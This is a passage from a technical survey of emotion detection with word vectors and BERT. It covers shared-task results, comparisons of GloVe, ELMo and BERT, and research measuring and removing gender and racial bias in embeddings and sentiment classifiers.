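The weighted sum of the values is (0, 0.73), so the new vector for "sick" is (1, 0.41). The joy classifier from the earlier example, which multiplies the second number by 5 and applies a sigmoid, gives a probability of 0.89. In "My dog was sick", if "dog" has the same key as "concert" but the value (0, −0.5), the new vector is (1, −0.69) and the probability of joy is 0.03. With the static vector, the classifier gave 0.17 for both sentences.

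The standard version, BERT-base, has twelve such layers, each with twelve sets of query, key and value matrices. Its vectors have 768 numbers. After each self-attention step, a small network processes each vector. Self-attention by itself ignores word order, so BERT adds a vector for each position to its input. Without these position vectors, "I was sad, not angry" and "I was angry, not sad" would again be indistinguishable.

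BERT learned its weights mainly by filling gaps. The training program hid about 15 per cent of the tokens in Wikipedia articles and books, and the network predicted them from the rest. In "That concert was ___", it can only make a good guess by using "concert". Devlin and colleagues stress that every layer of BERT uses the words on both sides, whereas ELMo runs its two directions separately and joins them afterwards. A BiLSTM on top of static vectors can also learn to combine "concert" with "sick", but only from a few thousand labelled tweets. BERT has already learned much of this from unlabelled text, along with that text's social biases.

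### Fine-tuning a network instead of a table

A researcher adapts BERT to emotion detection by adding one output layer and continuing to train all the weights on the labelled texts. With six emotions, the new layer has 6 × 768 = 4,608 weights and six constants. The other roughly 110 million weights start from their pre-trained values and change in very small steps over a few passes through the data.

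Fine-tuning word2vec or GloVe changes only the vectors of words that occur in the labelled texts. In BERT, nearly all the weights belong to matrices that process every word, so training on a text that contains "furious" also changes the vectors that BERT computes for "livid". The change may not help, but this sharing explains why fine-tuning became the normal way to use BERT, although it had been risky for static vectors on small emotion data sets.

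BERT can also stay frozen and supply vectors to a separate classifier, as ELMo does. Comparisons between BERT and GloVe mean different things depending on whether the researchers froze BERT or fine-tuned it.

### 2018: tweets with the emotion word removed

Many tweets in the earlier data sets contained a word or hashtag that nearly revealed the emotion label. For the 2018 Implicit Emotions task, the organisers collected tweets containing "sad", "happy", "disgusted", "surprised", "angry", "afraid" or one of their synonyms, and replaced that word with a marker. Systems had to predict which of the six emotions the missing word expressed, according to *IIIDYT at IEST 2018* (2018). In one tweet, for example, the writer is "___ that he wasn't alone".

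The missing word supplies the label, so the data set needed no annotators and could be very large. Pecar, Farkas and colleagues (2018), in *NL-FIIT at IEST-2018*, give the size as about 150,000 training tweets, compared with one or two thousand per emotion in the other competitions. But the label is the emotion of the missing word, which may differ from the emotion a reader would attribute to the writer.

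A language model suits this task well, since predicting missing words is close to what it was trained to do. In *Amobee at IEST 2018*, the winning team of Rozental, Fleischer and Kelrich (2018) trained a transformer language model on a large collection of tweets, used it to estimate the probability of each of the six emotions, and combined it with other models, reaching a macro-F1 of 0.7145. Other teams combined older and newer methods. In *NTUA-SLP at IEST 2018*, Chronopoulou, Margatina and colleagues (2018) started their LSTM networks from word2vec vectors, language models trained on tweets, and a network trained on sentiment. *IIIDYT at IEST 2018* passed ELMo vectors through a BiLSTM and kept the largest value in each dimension.

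Pecar and colleagues compared different word vectors in the same BiLSTM, changing nothing else. Macro-F1 was 0.655 with GloVe vectors trained on Twitter and 0.665 with ELMo, which they tried after the deadline. On the 28,756 tweets in their results, each score has a margin of error of about half a point, so the one-point gain is probably real, though each figure comes from a single training run. Replacing similar emoji with a common symbol, along with other cleaning, made a larger difference, raising the GloVe score from 0.626 to 0.655.

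Pecar and colleagues also tried three ready-made encoders that turn a whole tweet into one vector. Without fine-tuning, these scored only 0.50 to 0.54. One reason they suggest is that 150,000 labelled tweets are enough to train a BiLSTM well, so a fixed sentence vector adds little. The small gain from ELMo fits this explanation, since Peters and colleagues found that ELMo helps most when labels are scarce.

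### EmoContext 2019: conversations in three turns

In EmoContext, a 2019 competition, systems labelled the last message in a three-message conversation as "happy", "sad", "angry" or "others". They were scored by F1 over the three emotions, excluding "others". About half of the 30,160 training conversations were emotional, but only 14 per cent of the 5,509 test conversations were. A system that learned the training proportions would therefore find emotion far too often in the test set.

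Huang, Trabelsi and Zaïane (2019), in *ANA at SemEval-2019 Task 3*, corrected for this by weighting each training example. The weight was the label's expected share of the test set divided by the label's share of the training set. They assumed that each emotion would make up 5 per cent of the test set and "others" 85 per cent. A happy conversation therefore had a weight of 5 / 14.07 = 0.36, and one labelled "others" had a weight of 85 / 49.56 = 1.72.

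Their own network joined a GloVe vector and an ELMo vector for each word and passed them through a BiLSTM. To the result for each message they added a vector from DeepMoji, the network trained to predict emoji. A second BiLSTM then ran over the three messages. They compared it with simpler versions and with a fine-tuned BERT, using the larger model of 24 layers:

| System | F1 for the three emotions, combined |
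|---|---|
| GloVe and ELMo, three messages joined into one text | 0.694 |
| The same with DeepMoji | 0.693 |
| GloVe, ELMo and DeepMoji, with a second BiLSTM over the messages | 0.767 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.763 |

DeepMoji made no difference when the messages were joined into one text. Processing the messages separately and then in order gained seven points, so the structure of the conversation mattered more here than an additional kind of vector. Huang and colleagues' network beat BERT by about a third of a point, or roughly three of the 788 emotional test conversations. Combining the two systems gave a score of 0.771 and fifth place among 165 teams.

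Results varied widely even among static vectors. Polignano, de Gemmis and Semeraro (2019), in *SWAP at SemEval-2019 Task 3*, combined a CNN with a BiLSTM and tested it with different vectors. On the organisers' development data, the model scored 0.580 with Google News word2vec vectors and 0.596 with GloVe. Adding skip-gram vectors that they had trained on just 1.1 million tweets raised the word2vec score to 0.711 but the GloVe score only to 0.643. These results give limited support for matching vectors to the text, because the development data contained only about 417 emotional conversations and they ran each setting once. Their final system used word2vec with the tweet vectors and scored 0.709 in the competition.

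*GWU NLP Lab at SemEval-2019 Task 3* preferred fastText among the static vectors and also compared it with ELMo in the same GRU network. Averaged over five runs, F1 over all four labels was 83.4 per cent for fastText and 83.1 for ELMo. With added features from emotion and sentiment lexicons, the scores were 85.3 and 85.5. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.8, so both comparisons are ties, but the reported training times for ELMo are about three times as long. *GWU NLP Lab* placed 144th, with an F1 of 56.0 per cent on the emotions alone. Most of its high overall score came from the "others" label, and switching between fastText and ELMo did not correct that.

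### GoEmotions

Most of the data sets so far had between three and eleven emotions. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) had people label 58,009 Reddit comments, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Three raters read each comment, and two more joined if the three had no label in common. The list has twelve positive emotions, including gratitude, pride and relief, while Ekman's has only one, joy.

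Demszky and colleagues dropped every label that only one rater had chosen, then trained two systems on 80 per cent of the remaining comments, about 43,000. One was BERT-base with an added sigmoid output layer, fine-tuned as a whole, and the other was a BiLSTM. They repeated the test with the emotions merged into broader groups.

| Labels | Number of labels | BERT, macro-F1 | BiLSTM, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
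| All emotions and neutral | 28 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Ekman's six and neutral | 7 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Positive, negative, ambiguous, neutral | 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

These scores don't establish how much BERT gains over static vectors, though they are often taken as a measure of it. The paper reports the BiLSTM's size, learning rate and other settings, but not which word vectors the model used or whether they were pre-trained. If the vectors started from random values, part of the gap is the gain from pre-training, which GloVe would also have provided.

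BERT did best on emotions that people express with a few typical words. Its F1 was 0.86 for gratitude, whose most telling word is "thanks", and 0.80 for amusement, whose most telling word is "lol". It was 0.15 for relief and 0 for grief, the rarest emotion, which BERT confused with sadness. Raters also agreed much more on gratitude (kappa 0.75) than on grief (0.10), so the labels limit how well any vectors can do. Scores have risen slowly since. *Emo Pillars* (2025) lists a macro-F1 of 0.48 for the BERT-based system in *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* and 0.52 for a system from 2024. It reports 0.54 for a BERT that had already learned the same 28 labels from other text. Before fine-tuning on the Reddit comments, that model scored 0.28.

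GoEmotions also helped with smaller data sets. Demszky and colleagues fine-tuned BERT first on its Reddit comments and then on one of nine other collections, including ISEAR and the tweets of the 2018 competition. With only 100 or 200 labelled examples from ISEAR, the tweets or a third set, this two-step training clearly beat fine-tuning BERT on those examples alone. The advantage almost disappeared when 80 per cent of each collection was available. Freezing everything except the last layer generally helped only up to a few hundred examples, much as frozen word2vec vectors had suited the smallest data sets.

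### Frozen BERT, GloVe and random vectors

In *Contextual Embeddings*, Arora, May and colleagues (2020) asked when contextual vectors justify the extra computation. (This is a different group from the Arora, Li and colleagues who studied word senses.) They trained the same classifier on three sets of frozen vectors, which were BERT-base with 768 numbers per vector, GloVe with 300, and random vectors with 800 that contain no information about meaning. For sentence classification, they used Kim's CNN and data sets that Kim had also used. Four of the six data sets are about sentiment, and none is about emotions such as anger or fear.

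| Data set | BERT, per cent correct | GloVe, points behind BERT | Random, points behind BERT | Share of data with which BERT still beat GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions in news (MPQA) | 89.6 | 0.9 | 4.7 | all |
| Subjective or objective (SUBJ) | 97.7 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 1/16 |
| Product reviews (CR) | 88.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1/4 |
| Question types (TREC) | 95.8 | 6.0 | 10.3 | 1/4 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 91.6 | 6.4 | 11.2 | 1/64 |
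| Film reviews (MR) | 85.9 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 1/16 |

The last column shows the smallest share of the training data on which a classifier using BERT vectors still did better than one using GloVe vectors and all of the data. The shares tested were 1, 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256. On the MR film reviews, BERT with about 600 labelled sentences did better than GloVe with about 10,000. This matters more to emotion researchers than the gap on the full data, because they rarely have 10,000 labelled sentences.

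The gap also depends on the classifier. Arora and colleagues tested the SST reviews again as part of a collection of language-understanding tasks, this time with a BiLSTM instead of the CNN. BERT scored nearly the same, at 91.3 per cent, but GloVe was now 12.8 points behind. Across the collection, the gap ranged from 2.5 to 40.1 points. It was largest on judging whether a sentence is grammatical, which depends almost entirely on how its words fit together.

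With more training data, GloVe and the random vectors improved quickly and generally narrowed the gap. Random vectors can work because, when they are long, they are nearly at right angles to each other, so a network can learn separately what each word means for the task, much like a bag-of-words classifier. Pre-training mainly gives the network a head start, which matters less as the labelled data grows. Arora and colleagues report that GloVe and random vectors matched BERT on tasks with very large training sets at one large technology company, but the tasks are confidential and they present this only as an anecdote.

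They then looked for kinds of text on which context helps most, and measured three properties of each sentence:

- complexity: the average distance between words that depend on each other grammatically, such as a verb and its subject
- ambiguity: whether the sentence mixes words from favourable and unfavourable training sentences
- unseen words: the share of its words that never occur in the training data

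For ambiguity they take, for each word, the share of training sentences containing it that are positive, and average these shares over the sentence to get *p*. The measure is the entropy

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and falls to 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. Three words with shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 average 0.6, and *H* is 0.97. If all three had a share of 0.9, *H* would be 0.47. The first sentence is harder because its words point in opposite directions.

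For each property, Arora and colleagues split the test sentences at the median and checked whether BERT's lead was larger in the upper half, using the six sentence data sets and a task of finding names in news. Against random vectors, the lead was larger in 19 of 21 cases. Against GloVe, it was larger in five of seven cases for complexity and six of seven for ambiguity, but in only two of seven for unseen words. GloVe therefore handles words missing from the training data about as well as BERT does. Static vectors came into emotion detection because of this problem, as with "furious" and "livid", and had largely solved it. BERT's advantage is in reading sentences whose words have to be interpreted together.

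These are the costs they give:

| | BERT-base | GloVe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the vectors of one sentence | about 10 milliseconds on a graphics processor | negligible | negligible |
| Storage | 440 MB | 480 MB for 400,000 words | 1.6 MB for 400,000 words |
| Pre-training | 4 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips | not given | none |

GloVe is faster than BERT but takes up slightly more space. At 10 milliseconds per tweet, BERT takes 2.8 hours to process a million tweets one at a time, though batches are faster. Fine-tuning BERT requires another 5 to 10 GB of memory for intermediate results. Arora and colleagues did no fine-tuning, to isolate what the pre-trained vectors contribute, so their table probably understates what BERT can do.

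### GloVe and transformers on emotion data

Some later studies compared GloVe with transformers on emotion data and found small gaps. Rezapour (2024), in *Emotion Detection with Transformers*, trained an LSTM on GloVe vectors and compared it with several transformers related to BERT. The LSTM had an accuracy of 90 per cent. The best transformer, a model trained on 58 million tweets and already fine-tuned for emotion, reached 92 per cent, and DistilBERT reached 89 per cent.

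Rezapour used only the GoEmotions comments that had a single label, and only those labelled anger, admiration, amusement or love. That left 8,455 comments, of which 2,537 were for testing. Admiration, amusement and love are among the emotions that BERT recognised best in the original study, with F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.80, because words such as "great", "lol" and "love" make them easy to identify. The selection also leaves out neutral comments, which any real system has to recognise. A score of 90 per cent on it is therefore little evidence of how well a model would do on the full task, where BERT's macro-F1 was 0.46.

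With 2,537 test comments, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so the two-point gap is only just large enough to notice. Rezapour also used a single random split. All the models should have been tested on the same number of angry comments, but the row for anger adds up to 380 for one model, 528 for another and 614 for a third. The labels were apparently mixed up, which makes the results for individual emotions unusable but need not affect the overall accuracy.

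In *Comparative Analysis of Transformer-Based and Neural Network Models for Emotion Detection* (*Informatica*, 2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues sorted tweets into six emotions. ALBERT, a version of BERT that saves memory by reusing the same weights in every layer, was right 86.38 per cent of the time, and DistilBERT 84.35 per cent. A network of three convolutional and three LSTM layers reached 83.79 per cent when it learned its own word vectors from the tweets, but only 75.61 per cent when it used GloVe vectors.

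A training failure is a more likely explanation for this result than harm from the pre-trained vectors, since such harm would contradict the experiments of Kim and of Buechel and colleagues. The network with GloVe did not recognise a single tweet labelled "love" or "surprise", the two rarest emotions, and neither did a plain CNN without GloVe vectors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some words lacked a GloVe vector, but their vocabulary held only 3,000 words, and GloVe covers nearly all common English words. They also contradict themselves by describing the GloVe vectors as adjusted during training, then attributing the network's speed to the vectors being fixed.

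The paper's significance test is inconclusive, with a p-value of 0.25 for the difference between the networks with and without GloVe, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The smallest p-value in the table, 0.031, is the lowest this test can produce from six pairs of numbers, so the test probably compared one score per emotion and ignored how many tweets each score was based on.

The narrow gap between ALBERT and the network without GloVe doesn't show that transformers add little, because Zhang and colleagues froze both transformers and trained only two added layers. They also removed punctuation and very common words from the tweets. Standard lists of such words include "not", and Rezapour's best model did slightly better when its input kept them. The journal received Zhang's paper in November 2024, but its models date from 2019. The paper doesn't state how many tweets it used, so readers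 can't calculate a margin of error for its scores.

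## 2016 to 2026: social bias in the vectors and in the emotion scores built on them

Word2vec, GloVe and fastText learn from text in which people write differently about women and men, or about black and white Americans. The vectors record those differences just as they record that "livid" resembles "furious". An emotion classifier built on them may therefore give two otherwise identical sentences different scores because one mentions Emily and the other Shaniqua.

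### Gender in the Google News vectors

The vector arithmetic that leads from "king" to "queen" also reproduces stereotypes. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that in the Google News vectors this arithmetic turns "computer programmer" into "homemaker", and that "father" is to "doctor" as "mother" is to "nurse". Professional journalists wrote many of the articles these vectors were trained on, so the source text was not especially crude.

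To measure the effect, they subtracted the vector of "he" from that of "she" and checked how far each occupation lay along the resulting direction. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege at the "he" end. Ten American crowd workers also judged whether each occupation was stereotypically male or female, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the words' positions. GloVe vectors trained on web pages put the occupations in much the same order (a correlation of 0.81), so the effect is not limited to word2vec or to news text.

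They also used a program to find pairs of words that differ as "she" and "he" do. A majority of crowd workers judged 72 of the top 150 pairs appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", and 29 stereotyped, such as "nurse" and "surgeon". Another stereotyped pair, "giggle" and "chuckle", describes how people show feelings.

Counting words would not have uncovered this bias, because writers tend to leave out what they think readers will assume. "Male nurse", for example, is several times as common as "female nurse". A word vector depends on all of a word's neighbours, so "nurse" can end up near "she" even if the two words seldom occur together.

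### The association test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, *Science*, 2017) adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology to word vectors. In the original test, people sort words as fast as they can. They are quicker when they have to label flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than the other way round, and psychologists use the difference in speed to measure association. The adapted version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), uses cosine similarity instead of speed.

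The test needs two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word *w* gets a score for how much closer it is to *A* than to *B*:

*s*(*w*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*.

The effect size compares the two sets of targets:

*d* = (mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* over all the target words.

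Suppose a name has an average cosine similarity of 0.25 with the pleasant words and 0.15 with the unpleasant ones. Its score is the difference, 0.10. A second name from the same group scores 0.02, and two names from another group score 0.04 and −0.04. The group averages are 0.06 and 0, and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.05. The effect size is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, 0.06 / 0.05 = 1.2. To check whether chance could explain this, the test divides the four names into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger than the real one. This happens in one of the six possible divisions, so the p-value is 1/6, which is weak evidence of a real difference. The real tests used many more words.

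The study's 2016 draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan), applied the test to the GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens. The effect size, which has a maximum of 2, was 1.50 for flowers against insects and 1.41 for names common among European Americans against names common among African Americans (p < 10⁻⁸ for the names). The European American names were closer to words such as "love", "peace" and "happy", and the African American names to words such as "murder", "filth" and "grief". Both lists of attribute words include names of emotions, so the result is directly relevant to emotion detection.

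People who take the original test on names show an effect size of 1.17, but this figure is not comparable with the WEAT one. The human effect size is based on variation among people and the WEAT one on variation among words, so WEAT cannot measure how much the writers of the text differed. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also had to drop some African American names that were too rare in the text. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that WEAT is sensitive to word frequency and to the choice of word lists, so the exact size of the effect is less reliable than its direction.

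The same vectors also contain accurate information. Across 50 occupations, how much closer a job's name was to female words than to male words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that job who are women. No property of the vectors separates such facts from prejudice. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue that people can recognise a prejudice only by its harmful consequences, so no algorithm can find and remove it without knowledge of society.

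### Sentiment lexicons and other groups

Most early studies looked at gender and used short lists of words. Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, found 28 papers on bias in word vectors, of which 26 discussed gender and none considered bias against men. Rozado then tested seven downloadable sets of vectors (one from word2vec, four from GloVe and two from fastText) with a lexicon of 3,623 positive and negative words.

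For each social category, Rozado built an axis by subtracting one group of words from another, for example "male", "man" and "men" from "female", "woman" and "women". The positive and negative words of the lexicon each have a position on this axis. If the positive words tend to lie towards the female end, the vectors associate women with positive sentiment. The results were as follows:

| Axis | Side closer to positive words |
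|---|---|
| Women and men, general words | women, in most sets |
| Women's and men's first names | neither, in five of seven sets |
| African American and white first names | white names, in most sets |
| Young and old | young |
| High and middle or working class | high |
| Christians and Muslims | Christians, mildly to moderately |
| Liberals and conservatives | liberals |

The seven sets of vectors gave largely similar results, with an average correlation of 0.77. Sixteen other lexicons also gave similar results, and leaving out a quarter of the words that define an axis made almost no difference. The findings are therefore fairly robust, but their causes are less clear. Rozado doubts that the word "bias" fits all the findings. Negative words may lie close to words for old people partly because texts about old age often mention illness.

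The positive words around women are consistent with the findings of Bolukbasi and colleagues, since "homemaker" can be both a stereotype and a pleasant word. They point out that even flattering associations can do harm by weakening a link to words such as "professional". *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018), using a larger list, likewise found European American names closer to pleasant words, but it found no clear difference in sentiment between men's and women's names.

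These studies looked for biases their designers already had in mind. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) instead searched three public sets of vectors automatically and found associations with race, gender, religion and age that crowd workers mostly recognised as common stereotypes. Its method could help find biases about groups an American researcher might overlook, such as Indian castes, which surnames can reveal.

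### How a name gets a sentiment score

A classifier learns which parts of the vector space go with which emotion, and any word in those parts contributes to the score. In the earlier example, "She was livid" had a probability of anger of 0.60, with a vector of (0.1, 0.2) for "she". If the vector for "he" were (0, 0.2), "He was livid" would have a probability of 0.51. This can happen even if the training labels contain no difference between men and women, because the classifier only has to learn that the first number in a vector indicates anger.

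Robyn Speer, who developed the ConceptNet Numberbatch vectors, demonstrated the effect in 2017 in ConceptNet's programming tutorial *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. Speer used GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion tokens and a standard list of positive and negative words to train a logistic regression classifier to tell positive words from negative ones. The classifier was right for 95 per cent of the words held back for testing. A word's score is the log probability that it is positive minus the log probability that it is negative, and a sentence's score is the average of its words' scores.

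| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |

The first four sentences each have four words and differ only in the name, so the names' scores differ four times as much as the sentences' scores. "Emily" is 10.8 points above "Shaniqua". On the same scale, "easygoing" (8.7) is 11.6 points above "undecided" (−2.8). The training list consists of opinion words, so the difference between the names can come only from their vectors. When Speer added 800 neutral words to the training data, the results hardly changed.

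Pre-trained vectors became useful because they let a classifier score words it had not seen in training, such as "livid". The same mechanism lets it score an unseen name or nationality, and the score reflects whatever the text used to train the vectors associated with that word.

### 8,640 sentences and 219 systems

The 2018 competition on emotion in tweets included a hidden test for social bias. The teams also ran their systems on a second set of sentences of unknown origin, and the organisers explained its purpose only after the competition. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) describes this set, the Equity Evaluation Corpus, and the results.

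Kiritchenko and Mohammad generated the 8,640 short English sentences of the Equity Evaluation Corpus from eleven templates. Seven templates contain an emotion word, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking", and four are neutral, as in "I saw Latoya in the market". Each template refers to a person in one of 60 ways. Forty are first names, ten for each combination of gender and race (African American or European American), and twenty are matched phrases such as "my sister" and "my brother". The emotion words cover anger, fear, joy and sadness at different strengths.

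A fair system should give the same score to two sentences that differ only in the gender or race of the person. Fifty teams had submitted 219 sets of predictions for the intensity of the four emotions and for valence. For each set, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared 1,584 pairs of scores for gender and 144 for race, where each race pair consisted of the average over 20 African American names and the average over 20 European American names. They counted a system as biased if its scores differed consistently in one direction, using a strict significance threshold because they ran 438 tests.

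These are the results for gender, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column covers the larger group of biased systems and gives their average score difference, counting only pairs whose scores differed in the direction of that group's bias.

| Score | No consistent difference | Higher for women | Higher for men | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 12 | 21 | 13 | 0.019 |
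| Fear | 11 | 12 | 23 | 0.025 |
| Joy | 12 | 25 | 8 | 0.024 |
| Sadness | 12 | 18 | 16 | 0.023 |
| Valence | 5 | 22 | 9 | 0.023 |

And for race:

| Score | No consistent difference | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 11 | 28 | 7 | 0.008 |
| Fear | 5 | 29 | 12 | 0.011 |
| Joy | 8 | 7 | 30 | 0.012 |
| Sadness | 6 | 35 | 5 | 0.012 |
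| Valence | 3 | 4 | 29 | 0.011 |

About 76 per cent of the submissions showed gender bias and 85 per cent showed racial bias. The pattern was clearer for race, as most systems gave sentences containing African American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and lower scores for joy and valence. The direction of the gender bias depended on the emotion, and the systems were almost evenly split on sadness.

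The average differences are small, at most 3 per cent of the scale, and with 1,584 pairs even a tiny but consistent difference is statistically significant. The figures for race are smaller partly because averaging over 20 names smooths out the effect of any single name. The largest difference for an individual pair was 0.34. Whether these differences matter depends on how the scores are used. If a company first answers messages with an anger score above 0.5, a shift of 0.01 changes the order only for messages very close to 0.5, but a shift of 0.34 would change it for many. Longer texts may also mention several people, and the effects could add up.

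A system without a consistent difference was not necessarily fair to each person. On anger, the twelve systems in this group had average differences of about 0.042 in favour of women in some pairs and 0.043 in favour of men in others, more than twice the average difference in the group that favoured women. They reacted strongly to the change of person, but in no regular direction. Most of them also did badly on the real tweets. Higher accuracy did not bring fairness. Among the five most accurate systems for each emotion, gender made no consistent difference in three for anger and in one each for joy and sadness. Race made no consistent difference in one system each for anger and fear, and in none for the other scores.

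Baziotis and colleagues in Athens, whose system came second in emotion intensity, reported average differences for their own system of 0.001 for anger, −0.003 for fear, 0.004 for joy, 0.002 for sadness and 0.005 for valence. Their table also lists an "overall" difference, which reaches 0.010 for joy. The differences are statistically significant but negligible for most purposes. The table gives no separate figures for gender and race and no explanation of the minus sign, and an average near zero can hide larger differences in individual pairs that cancel out.

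The test's sentences are also simpler than real tweets, and they all describe people from an outsider's point of view. They cannot show whether a system understands tweets by African American and white writers equally well.

### Which part of the system is responsible

A competition system combines vectors, labelled tweets, lexicons and often a pre-trained sentence encoder, and any of these could be the source of the bias. Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran a baseline support vector machine that used only the words in the labelled tweets. Its scores also depended on gender and race, so the labelled tweets contain some bias.

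But the baseline gave European American names higher scores for all four emotions and African American names higher valence, which is the opposite of what most systems did for anger, fear, sadness and valence. The labelled tweets therefore cannot explain the common pattern for race, which more likely comes from other resources, such as word vectors and lexicons. The size of the effect fits this explanation. The baseline's differences by race varied by less than 0.002, probably because most of the names hardly occurred in the training tweets and had almost no weight. Its differences by gender varied by 0.09 to 0.2, and words such as "she" and "my mom" are common in tweets.

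Changing only the vectors is a more direct test. Speer trained the same classifier on the same word list with three sets of vectors and scored 153 first names from four groups (white, black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim). The measure of bias was the F-value, the variation between the groups divided by the variation within them. (It is unrelated to the F1 score.)

Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings* (2019), used the same word list and a similar classifier to score words for nationalities and religions. They took the predicted probability that each word is negative and divided it by the sum over all the words in the group, which gives shares *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. If all the words were equally negative, every share would be 1/*n*. Their measure is the distance from that ideal:

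RNSB = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ · log(*p*ᵢ / (1/*n*)).

Relative negative sentiment bias (RNSB) is 0.20 for three nationalities whose shares of negative sentiment are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 0 when the three shares are equal. Because RNSB uses only shares, negative-sentiment probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 give the same result as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, although in the first case the classifier would consider none of the words negative.

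| Vectors | Names, F-value | Nationalities, RNSB | Religions, RNSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 13.0 | 0.623 | 0.369 |
| word2vec | 15.6 | 0.195 | 0.103 |
| ConceptNet | 3.8 | 0.010 | 0.029 |

Within each column, the labels and the type of classifier are the same, so the vectors cause the differences. Whether GloVe or word2vec is less biased depends on the test, so neither is safer in general. The ConceptNet Numberbatch vectors are the least biased in all three columns. Their April 2017 release includes a step that removes several kinds of prejudice, but the vectors also combine several sources with a database of common-sense knowledge, so the removal step may not be the only reason. They also classified sentiment words slightly more accurately than GloVe, at 97.5 per cent against 95.0. Speer concludes that fairness does not reduce accuracy. That holds for this task, but in one of Seyeditabari's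 experiments on emotion in tweets, Numberbatch was about four points behind fastText.

A missing vector can also cause bias. Perspective, a tool from an offshoot of Google, scores how "toxic" an online comment is. In ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, Speer argued that Perspective behaved like the classifier in the tutorial. According to ConceptNet, the Perspective team replied that the tool had no inherent bias against non-white names, and that names such as "DeShawn" scored higher only because of how it handled words outside its vocabulary. All the typical white American names were in the vocabulary. Even if the team's explanation is right, the system treated people differently, because whether a name had a vector depended on how often it appeared in the source text.

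### Does bias in the vectors predict bias in the application?

In the experiments with Speer's word list, the classifier is trained on single words, so a name in a sentence counts as much as any other word. A network trained on whole sentences can learn to ignore some of the information in the vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether a higher WEAT score leads to a more biased application.

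They trained word2vec and fastText vectors, then made them more or less stereotyped in two ways. The first was to remove up to 5 per cent of the training text, choosing sentences that confirm or contradict a stereotype. The second was to adjust the finished vectors with Attract-Repel, which pulls chosen pairs of words together and pushes others apart, much like counter-fitting. After each change they measured WEAT again, kept the vectors frozen, and trained new systems on them for two applications. The first was coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. A biased system does this worse when "she" refers to a farmer. The second was hate speech detection, where a biased system is more accurate on tweets about men than on tweets about women, or the reverse.

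Across hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish, they found no reliable link between WEAT scores and bias in the application. The correlation was moderately high in a handful of conditions and absent or negative in most. They recommend testing the application directly for bias.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the measurements of bias in the vectors and in the applications often concerned different stereotypes. One WEAT list tests whether the vectors link men with mathematics and women with the arts, while the coreference test is about occupations. They repeated the experiment with word lists taken from each application's test data. For hate speech, they picked the words most typical of hateful and harmless tweets, and of tweets about men and women or by white-sounding and African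 American-sounding writers. They also added a version of RNSB. The correlations were now moderate to high for some measures of bias in the applications, but still weak or absent for the others.

Neither study tested emotion detection. Hate speech detection is the closer of the two applications, since it also sorts tweets into categories, and its system was Kim's CNN with frozen vectors. Bias in the vectors predicted bias in the application only in some settings, so a low WEAT score is probably weak evidence that an emotion classifier is fair.

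This doesn't contradict the experiments in which only the vectors changed. WEAT is built on cosine similarity, which is a poor guide to what a trained classifier does with the vectors, as with "happy" and "sad". The labels also matter, since a classifier trained on hate speech data in which annotators misread African American English as offensive can learn that bias even if the vectors have none.

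### Removing the bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father" into one gender direction *g*, a vector of length 1. They then removed this direction from every word that should be neutral:

new *w* = (*w* − (*w* · *g*) *g*) / |*w* − (*w* · *g*) *g*|.

The product *w* · *g* measures how far the word lies along the gender direction, and the division restores the vector's length to 1. A second step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both. This step also erases real differences, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb for exempting something from a new rule. The method also needs a list of words to leave alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues started with 218 words that are gendered by definition, such as "sister", and trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449.

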